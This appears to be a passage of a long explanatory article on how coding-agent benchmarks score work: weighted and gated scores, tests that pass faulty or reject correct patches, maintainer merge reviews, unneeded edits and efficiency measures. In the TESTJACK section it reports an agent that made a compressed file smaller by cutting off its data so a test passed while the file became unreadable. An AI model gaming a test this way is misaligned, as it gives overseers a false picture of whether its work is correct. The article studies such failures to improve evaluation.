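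The stated weights can also be misleading. If correctness and design each count for half, but the agents' correctness scores range from 40 to 90 and their design scores only from 70 to 74, correctness will decide almost every place in the ranking.

A gate prevents offsetting by requiring a minimum level before the agent receives any credit. If the benchmark in the first example required a review score of at least 50, the agent with 90 and 40 would receive nothing, while the agent with 75 and 100 would keep its 80 points. In Reynolds's example from legal research, a memo fails if it cites a source nobody can find, however good the rest is.

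*SWE-Game* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and repair computer games, adds scores for one task and multiplies them for the other. For building a game, it adds weighted scores, with 85% for objective measures and 15% for the judgement of a model that can interpret images. For repairing a bug, it multiplies four factors between 0 and 1, including how far the agent restored the game and whether the result passes validity checks. If any factor is zero, the whole score is zero. Multiplication also penalises partial weaknesses more heavily than addition does. For example, the product of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.36, while their average is 0.65.

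Another way to penalise weaknesses is the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1 ÷ score. The benchmark SWE-fficiency uses it to summarise how much agents speed up existing code. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, found that the worst ten of 498 tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the score's weight, depending on the submission. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task accounts for 33.6%. A score like this makes severe failures visible but reflects little of the agent's performance on the other 488 tasks.

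Gates also have drawbacks. If the threshold is a review score of 50, a submission that scores 49 gets no credit, and the gate treats scores of 50 and 100 the same. Gates also magnify measurement errors. For example, a gate based on ProjDevBench's imperfect code reviewer would sometimes remove all credit for good work.

A submission that fails one test is rejected, however well it does on the others. But the acceptance rate is an average across submissions, so successes on easy functional tasks can offset failures on every task with a strict memory limit.

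### The case for a single number

A single number is easy to understand and to follow over time. It also always produces a ranking, whereas separate scores may leave two agents without a clear order. Anyone choosing one agent must weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and a published formula at least makes the weights visible. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* criticizes averages but accepts that they are vital for tracking general progress.

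If one agent scores at least as well as another on every component, no choice of positive weights can rank it lower overall. The difference between their overall scores is w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ), where a and b are the two agents' scores on each component and w is that component's weight. None of these terms is negative, so the sum can't be either. Agents A and B in the first example can swap ranks when the weights change only because each is better than the other on at least one component.

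*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assigns each model one capability value and estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it distinguishes weaker from stronger models. These estimates allow comparisons between models that have taken different tests, provided that one underlying capability explains most of their results.

The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, recalculates its ranking with 11 other formulas, including the ordinary average and the lowest component score. The top three agents stay the same, with the same leader, and no agent moves more than two places.

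For coding agents, the best support comes from the overlap between the tasks they solve. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. When the 16 best agents were compared in pairs, the stronger agent also solved a median of 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved, compared with 77.4% if each agent's successes were spread over the tasks at random. If the overlap were 100%, a higher-scoring agent would solve everything its weaker rivals could and more. Agents A and B could share at most 56 of the 70 tasks each solves, or 80%, so pairs with profiles as different as theirs must be uncommon among these 16 agents.

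An agent can be weak on a rare type of task even if it solves mostly the same tasks as another agent. The two leading agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, 378 of them in common, so each solved 18 that the other did not. If 25 tasks (5% of the benchmark) were of one type, one agent could in principle solve 18 more of them than the other and still have the same total. The overlap also reflects only whether programs pass the tests, so it provides no evidence about their design.

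A single number is enough only if the qualities that matter to the user, including those the benchmark does not measure, rise together among the agents being compared. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, is close to 1 when a test's total score reliably separates those who take it. Liu and colleagues calculated a KR-20 of 0.994 for all 134 submissions but only 0.475 for the top ten, well below the 0.70 that researchers conventionally require for comparing groups. The total score therefore separates weak agents from strong ones much better than it separates the top ten from one another.

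A relationship between abilities can also weaken as models change. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which one common factor explained 92% of the variation between models from 2023 and 2024, but 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

Even if agents that do better on one quality also do better on the others, the average score can only be used to rank them. Suppose every agent fails all ten memory-limited tasks in the first example. The best agent could score 90% and be at least as good as its rivals on every type of task, but would still be unsuitable for a device with little memory.

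## How much of the code that passes is correct and fit to merge?

A benchmark's tests can pass faulty programs and fail correct ones, so an agent's score may be too high or too low. Even when a patch works, the people who maintain an open-source project may refuse to merge it into the official code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

### Tests that accept faulty patches

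SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the projects it covers. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a few tests to confirm their own fix, and the benchmark uses those tests to judge any other fix.

One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The agent has to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program, using an environment variable, which can only hold text. The test tries a single password, "secret", which is already text. Both of these lines therefore pass:

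```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # fails if the password is a number
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # converts the password to text first
```

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches that passed this task's tests without the conversion. It presents an automated method for strengthening such tests, in which a language model does most of the writing.

The method first targets code that the existing tests don't run. The model writes extra tests based on the task description and the developers' fix. A program then finds the nearby lines that affect the fix or depend on it, and a coverage tool shows which of those lines the tests still miss. The model writes more tests to cover them.

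A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. The original Django test runs the line that sets the password, but never with a number. The method therefore also has the model write plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix, called mutants, that pass the existing tests. A majority of three separate model judgements decides whether a mutant is relevant to the task and whether it behaves differently from the fix. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests, the model writes a new test that catches it. If a mutant behaves the same as the fix but fails a test, that test is too strict, and the model loosens it.

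Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. All had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The new leader, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 77.40% to 65.40%. All 30 agents changed rank, although the old and new rankings were similar overall (rank correlation 0.82).

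With the mutants, the new tests rejected at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 198 without them. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers inspected, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Most of the hidden faults were therefore ordinary functional errors, the kind that tests are meant to catch.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, they would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

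A task's requirements can also be unclear. The Django description, as the researchers summarise it, does not mention passwords stored as numbers, so a reviewer could reasonably disagree with the stricter test. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review Django patches that strengthened tests had labelled right or wrong. The models accepted far more "wrong" patches than they rejected "right" ones, and an exploratory analysis suggests that overly strict tests explain part of this. The paper recommends that people check whether each issue requires the behaviour that the failing test covers.

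### Tests written for a particular patch

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by basing the tests on the task description and tailoring them to each patch. An AI agent splits the description into requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. A test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. Another agent then decides, from the description alone, whether the task required the behaviour being tested.

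This approach can catch patches that exploit a particular test. In one task, the tests check that one compressed file is smaller than another but never decompress it. One agent's code cut off the end of the compressed data to make it smaller, which left the file unreadable.

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported results for 4,487 passing attempts by models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

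| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Found faulty | Share found faulty | Solve rate before | Solve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

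The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing attempts and 80% of the faulty ones. On SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% of passing attempts were faulty, well below the 19.78% that Yu and colleagues found. The two studies used different agents and standards, so the lower figure doesn't show that newer models make fewer hidden errors.

The result for DeepSWE is surprising because its tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects. The size of its tasks may explain the result, since larger tasks can have more requirements that the tests don't cover. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of these requirements, a passing patch has a 90% chance of meeting both when there are two (0.95²), but only a 60% chance of meeting all of them when there are ten (0.95¹⁰).

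How many passing patches count as faulty also depends on how much behaviour the task description is taken to require. Yao and colleagues tried a version of the audit that takes less work, in which a test that exposes a fault in one patch is reused on every other attempt at the same task. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, this version rejected 63.6% of the passing attempts, compared with 43.2% for the full audit. Only about half of the attempts it rejected also failed the full audit. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to descriptions that leave some behaviour unspecified.

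### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, and these flaws often caused the tests to reject correct solutions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task involves changing pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but the tests also require fixes for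 two others.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in the benchmark, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. If all 82 had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 83.6%.

Contamination may be part of the reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, a Django task, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the release notes for a later version of Django. An overly strict test can therefore favor a model that was trained on the original fix and reject equally good code from one that was not.

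OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks in several programming languages, and 731 of them are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

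Most of the flaws lower an agent's score, but one raises it:

| Flaw | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails because it differs from the original fix | Lowers it |
| Underspecified description | The tests require something the agent could not reasonably infer | Lowers it |
| Misleading description | The agent follows the description and fails the tests | Lowers it |
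| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete code passes | Raises it |

Low test coverage was the main problem chosen most often by human reviewers in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and by the AI investigation in 4.1%. The other flawed tasks, between 23% and 25% of the benchmark, have flaws that mostly lower the score. If no agent could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 76%, so an agent that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. It might have found the right function name by following the project's conventions, or reproduced the original fix from its training data.

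OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because of these findings. The same flaws were present throughout the eight months, so they don't explain the 57-point rise by themselves, but they make differences between agents near the top hard to interpret.

The audit probably underestimates how often weak tests let faulty code through. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks the filter selected, and Yao and colleagues found faults in 29.2% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.46 percentage points.

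Both kinds of error can be combined in one formula. Let p be the pass rate, a the share of passing programs that are faulty, and b the share of failing programs that are correct. The share of programs that are actually correct is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose 20% of passing programs are incorrect (a) and 20% of failing programs are correct (b). For an agent with a pass rate of 50%, the errors cancel out, because 40% + 10% = 50% of its programs are correct. For an agent with a pass rate of 90%, only 72% + 2% = 74% are correct. If the error rates stay the same, weak tests therefore matter more as agents improve, because more incorrect programs pass and fewer correct programs fail to offset them.

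### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Two of them work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

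The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged. Nobody told them which patches came from an AI model. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, since the agents had not been told to write any.

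The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Some of these rejections probably reflect differences in taste, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% ready to merge. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34%, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the agents' patches, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

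Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. In that case, 40% ÷ 68%, or about 59%, of the passing patches would be good enough to merge. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share would be (40 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or about 52%, so the adjustment may somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which could make its results too harsh. To check this, it had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. This is far fewer errors than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and a patch that fails a flawed test can still have faults of its own.

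The maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not solve the problem or had bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch damaged another part of the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too long, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.

The first two reasons mean that the tests missed a fault, which supports the findings of Yu and colleagues. Code quality is a separate matter, because a poorly written patch may still do exactly what the task requires.

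Maintainers rejected patches for reasons that differed between models, and the test scores did not show these differences. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Claude models. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were less serious because the code now passed the tests and maintainers objected only to its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

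METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks.

The gap between the test pass rate and the rate at which maintainers would merge the code varied by project, from 18.3 percentage points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the project's standards can't be separated from the reviewer's. There was also weak evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test pass rates. This difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their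 release.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study also used only one harness, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks.

A review can greatly improve the pass rate, but the effect depends on the reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% of 116 tasks alone and 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its drafts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.4% alone. Reviewing its own work didn't change its score, and a review by GPT-5.5 lowered it to 82.8%. These are test results, so they don't show whether maintainers would have accepted more of the patches.

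### Unneeded edits

A patch can also contain changes that the task did not require, which give reviewers more to read and may alter the program in ways nobody asked for. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 18 models and examined 7,660 of their patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified or DeepSWE. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring lines, removed one block at a time and ran the tests again. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

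On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' patches. Most of the extra edits were harmless or useful, because 61% were in test files and 13% in documentation. Outside the test files, the agents changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, the shares were about 20% for agents and 22% for developers.

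However, the measure depends on the quality of the tests. Of all the developers' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, a third can be removed one at a time without making the tests fail. Many of these blocks probably do something useful that no test checks. Goel and colleagues therefore used a stricter method that also compares how the program behaves with and without each block. Under this method, the agents were 4.5 percentage points behind the developers instead of 2.3 points ahead. But the method favors the developers because it uses their patch as the reference.

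When the researchers ran the programs with and without the unneeded code, 89% of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified changed the program's behaviour, for example by hiding an error that the program would otherwise have reported. Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. The agents wrote 83% of the blocks while writing the fix itself, and deleting temporary files and debugging messages would not remove those.

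A model's test score is a poor guide to how much unneeded code it writes. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the solve rate was almost unrelated to the share of needed code (rank correlation −0.10). On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code.

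When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify each part of their patches and remove what they could not justify, the models found 35.5% of the unneeded blocks of code. About a third of what they removed was needed, but only 1.8% of the patches stopped passing the tests as a result.

### Newer models and real merge decisions

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the changes now proposed to SwiftTerm, a software library for building terminal windows, involve AI. He writes that within a year, AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". This is one maintainer's experience with one project, and he gives no count of accepted patches. The benchmark FrontierCode offers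 more systematic evidence on recent models, since maintainers define what counts as mergeable in their own projects (Cognition, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

Records of real merge decisions are plentiful, but they are a poor substitute for blind reviews. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agent-written fixes meant to make software faster. Whether maintainers merged a fix was related to the agent's earlier record in the project and to whether the fix added or removed code. The study found no relationship between merging and the fix's type, description, tests or any measurements of its speed. A high merge rate may therefore partly reflect a project's trust in an agent.

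Whether merged code later needs fixing is another indication of its quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged changes, so much of the repair work did not fall to people, although someone still had to notice the fault.

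## When does an inefficient algorithm pass the tests?

An inefficient program passes if the test inputs are small enough, or the time limit long enough, for it to finish. One ProjDevBench project illustrates both conditions.

### Re-sorting a contest scoreboard

The project is a ranking system for programming contests like the ICPC, an international contest for university teams. Towards the end of such a contest, the organisers freeze the public scoreboard, and afterwards they reveal the hidden results one at a time. Lu and colleagues found that agents re-sorted all the teams after each reveal:

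```cpp
for (const Reveal& r : reveals) {
    r.team->update(r);
    std::sort(teams.begin(), teams.end(), ranksHigher);
}
```

Only one team's result has changed, so the others are still in the right order. A faster program keeps the teams in an ordered structure, such as a balanced tree, and moves just that one:

```cpp
for (const Reveal& r : reveals) {
    ranking.erase(r.team);
    r.team->update(r);
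    ranking.insert(r.team);
}
```

Sorting N teams takes about N log₂ N comparisons, so sorting them again for each of K reveals takes about K × N log₂ N. Finding a team's place in a balanced tree takes about log₂ N comparisons, so K reveals take about K log₂ N, ignoring a small constant factor.

| Contest | Re-sorting every team | Moving one team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 teams, 100 reveals | 66,000 steps | 660 steps | 100 |
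| 10,000 teams, 10,000 reveals | 1.3 billion steps | 133,000 steps | 10,000 |

Re-sorting makes (K × N log N) ÷ (K log N) = N times as many comparisons as the faster method, where N is the number of teams. If each comparison takes 5 nanoseconds, re-sorting takes 0.3 milliseconds in total in the small contest and the faster method takes 0.003 milliseconds, so both would pass any ordinary time limit. In the large contest, re-sorting would take 6.6 seconds and the faster method 0.7 milliseconds.

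This project has a 2-second time limit. If each comparison takes 5 nanoseconds, re-sorting stays within the limit up to about 5,700 teams and as many reveals. At 1 nanosecond, the maximum is about 12,000 of each. The slow program could therefore fail a test with 10,000 teams and 10,000 reveals on one machine and pass it on another.

In the same project, Lu and colleagues also found many tests in which the agents' programs crashed because of uninitialized variables. The benchmark's time-limit verdicts also leave out programs that would be slow only on inputs larger than those the judge used.

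### Why smaller inefficiencies are harder to detect

The agents also used C++'s ordered `map` where a hash table would have been enough. Finding an entry in the `map` takes about 7 comparisons with 100 entries, 13 with 10,000 and 20 with a million, while a hash table's average lookup time stays about the same. Going from 100 to 10,000 entries only about doubles the ratio between the two lookup times, whereas having 100 times as many teams made the ratio for re-sorting 100 times larger. The real difference is smaller than these counts suggest, because calculating a position in the hash table also takes several steps.

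A time limit can reject the slower program only if it is a small multiple of the faster program's running time. A limit that tight would also reject some good programs whenever the machine was busy.

Constant-factor slowdowns are harder to expose with large inputs. A program that does all its work twice takes twice as long at every input size, so a larger input makes the measurement more precise but does not increase the ratio.

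One way to check how a program's running time grows is to double the input and compare the times. Going from one million to two million items multiplies the running time by 2 for an O(n) program, by 2.1 for O(n log n) and by 4 for O(n²). The quadratic program stands out, but the 5% difference between the other two is easily lost in timing noise. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted each program five times to LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems. The longest reported time for a program was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case.

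### How to measure efficiency

The simplest measure is a program's running time divided by a reference solution's running time on the same input. A program that takes 3 seconds when the reference takes 2 has a ratio of 1.5.

Averaging such ratios over many tasks can be misleading. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, give the example of a model whose code runs half as fast as a rival's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. Its average speedup is (99 × 0.5 + 100) ÷ 100 = 1.495, so its code looks generally faster. The geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the ratios' product, is 0.53 and describes the typical task better. Rua and colleagues use the geometric mean for this reason.

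**Beyond.** Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, avoid extreme ratios by giving each program a score between 0 and 1. Their benchmark has 256 Python tasks from LeetCode, with an average of 18 past solutions per task. The score, called Beyond, is

(slowest − t) ÷ (slowest − fastest),

where t is the program's running time and the other two values are the times of the slowest and fastest past solutions. A program faster than all of them scores 1. A program slower than all of them scores 0, as does one that fails a test.

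If the past solutions take between 100 and 1,100 milliseconds, a program that takes 300 milliseconds scores (1,100 − 300) ÷ (1,100 − 100) = 0.8. Suppose the same model's program for a second task is correct but slower than every past solution, and its program for a third task is wrong. Both programs score 0. The model's pass rate is 67%, but its Beyond score is (0.8 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or 27%.

Du and colleagues describe Beyond as a percentile, but they acknowledge that this assumes the running times are spread evenly. If nine of ten past solutions took under 200 milliseconds and the tenth took 1,100, the program that takes 300 milliseconds would still score 0.8, although it is slower than nine of the ten.

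In *DSEffi-Bench*, a benchmark of data-science code, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the original formula gave 46.6% of correct programs a score above 0.95. They therefore use the logarithms of the times, which lowers the score in the example from 0.8 to 0.54. The original Beyond is still in use, for example in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model.

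**Computationally demanding inputs.** Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, EvalPerf, around inputs that require a lot of computation. For each task, a language model writes a generator that can produce inputs of any size, and the researchers double the size until a solution takes 20 seconds or uses 16 gigabytes of memory. Large inputs don't always require much computation. A primality check, for example, finishes quickly on most large numbers because they have a small divisor, so the generator has to produce large primes.

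The researchers kept a task only if its correct solutions fell into at least four groups that clearly differed in efficiency. With the new inputs, 121 tasks met this condition, compared with only 25 when using inputs from an existing set of correctness tests. A new program that scores 80% is at least as efficient as about 80% of the collected solutions.

EvalPerf counts the instructions the processor executes, a count that varies much less than running time. When Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation on four machines, from a desktop to a server, the models' average scores varied by at most 0.4%. However, an instruction count does not include the time a program spends waiting for memory or a disk.

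*BigO(Bench)* (2025) runs a program and estimates how its time and memory use grow with input size. If a program takes 10, 40 and 160 milliseconds for 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 items, its time quadruples whenever the input doubles, which indicates O(n²). The benchmark covers 3,105 problems. When asked to write programs with a specified growth rate, the best models tested in 2025 scored at most 6.5%, but much stronger models have appeared since.

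Noise, hardware and programming language affect these measures differently:

| Measure | Noise | Hardware | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time relative to a reference | Large for short runs; repetition reduces it | Mostly cancels if both programs run on the same machine | Needs a reference in the same language |
| Beyond | An error in the fastest or slowest time shifts every score for the task | Stayed consistent when Du and colleagues varied the processor share from a quarter of a core to a full core | Needs a set of solutions in each language |
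| Expensive inputs | Longer runs make it relatively smaller | A faster machine may need larger inputs | The same input can be too small for C++ and too large for Python |
| Instruction count | Very small | Depends on the type of processor | The same algorithm gives very different counts |
| Growth class | Can hide a logarithmic factor, rarely a factor of n | Processor speed cancels, but large inputs may no longer fit in fast memory | Usually the same, unless built-in functions use different algorithms |

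On one task in PerfArena, the typical Python solution took about 51 times as long as the typical C++ solution. A time limit that an efficient Python program could just meet would therefore let a C++ program pass even if it took about 50 times as long as an efficient one.

### Do existing tests reveal real differences?

Benchmarks designed to measure efficiency can also have inputs that are too small. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) re-examined four of them: *EffiBench* (2024), Mercury, EvalPerf and Enamel. EffiBench is the largest, with 1,000 tasks from LeetCode, and the four have 1,538 Python tasks in total. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that is supposed to be faster.

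The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests and compared the times statistically. The supposedly faster solution was measurably faster in only 94 tasks (6.1%). The share ranged from 4.3% for Mercury to 13.6% for EvalPerf. The other 93.9% includes both ties and tasks where the supposedly faster solution failed a test or ran out of time.

They then examined 308 of the remaining tasks by hand. In 15, the two solutions were identical, and in another 84 the changes, such as new variable names, would not be expected to affect speed. In the other 209 (68%), the second solution had a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests did not show the improvement.

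One of these tasks asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution checks every triple, which takes O(n³) steps, and the better one takes O(n²). The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so the ordinary solution checks at most 20 triples and the better one at most 14 pairs. With 1,000 numbers, those limits rise to 166 million triples and about 500,000 pairs.

Le and colleagues had language models write ten more demanding tests per task and repair those that did not work. On 1,345 tasks where the original tests had shown no difference, the new tests revealed a difference in 24% or 25% of tasks, depending on the model that wrote them. Even among the 209 tasks with a clear improvement, fewer than half showed a measurable difference. Some of the new tests were still too easy or called the wrong function, and some improvements may be too small to matter.

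The new tests also changed the results for AI-written code. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model's program was measurably faster than the ordinary solution:

| Model | Original tests | New tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 17.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only 3.5 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o-mini with the original tests, but 18.5 points ahead with the new ones. The small inputs in the original tests hid how fast its programs were. They would also hide an inefficient algorithm, since a program much slower than the ordinary solution would seem equally fast.

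### Data-science code

Le and colleagues studied short functions, most of them from programming exercises. In August 2026, Gong and colleagues studied more practical work, using 1,000 data-science tasks taken from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Two experienced programmers wrote the reference solutions. Each task has an average of 27 correctness tests and 12 tests with large inputs, and a program may take up to 5 seconds per test.

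The time limit removed very little of the variation in speed. Only 1.3% of the programs by the 16 models in the study exceeded it. Yet for the typical task, the slowest correct program took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. For a tenth of the tasks, it took at least 522 times as long.

Pass rates also said little about which models wrote the fastest code. The efficiency score in this table is the logarithmic version of Beyond, averaged only over the tasks that the model solved:

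| | Pass rate | Efficiency of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.2% | 73.6% |
| Human reference | 100% | 86.6% |

Gong and colleagues compared six models on the 131 tasks that all of them solved, to test whether Kimi-K2.5 had scored well because it solved only tasks on which fast code is easy to write. Kimi-K2.5 still led with 76.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 73.5%. In direct comparisons with other models, however, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that was at least 10% faster slightly more often than Kimi-K2.5 did. The two models are probably about equally good at writing fast code, even though their pass rates differ by 27 points.

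The researchers also looked for the cause of slowness in 868 pairs of correct programs, where one took at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Only 20.9% of the differences came from a worse algorithm in the sense of time complexity. More often, the slower program ignored a fast library function, looped over items one by one, stored its data in an unsuitable form, or used tools too heavy for the task. For example, these two lines use the Python library pandas to calculate a running maximum within each group of a table:

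```python
df.groupby('k').cummax()
df.groupby('k').apply(lambda g: g.cummax())
```

Both lines give the same results, but the second calls a Python function for every group and takes about ten times as long. For the leading proprietary models, a worse algorithm explained an even smaller share of the differences, 13.6%. A benchmark that measures only how running time grows with input size would therefore miss most of the inefficiency in this kind of code.

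The human reference solutions scored 13 points higher than the best model. *EffiBench-X* (2025), an earlier comparison across six programming languages, found a larger gap, with the best of 26 models reaching about 62% of human efficiency. But two of eight models beat the human baseline in *Evaluating Efficiency and Novelty of LLM-Generated Code for Graph Analysis* (Barati Nia, Dindoost and Bader, 2025), which gave models existing C programs for counting triangles in a network and asked for the fastest version they could write. Those two models combined known techniques, though their programs used more memory.

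### Rankings that change with the language

The most recent results come from PerfArena (November 2026). Rua and colleagues asked 13 models to solve 99 LeetCode problems and 10 problems that need heavy computation, each in seven programming languages. They obtained 9,455 correct programs and ran them on a single machine, repeating each timing seven times.

They compared two models only on problems that both had solved in the same language, and counted differences within the measurement noise as ties. From these comparisons they estimated how likely each model is to write a faster program than another model. The following results are for five of the models on the LeetCode problems:

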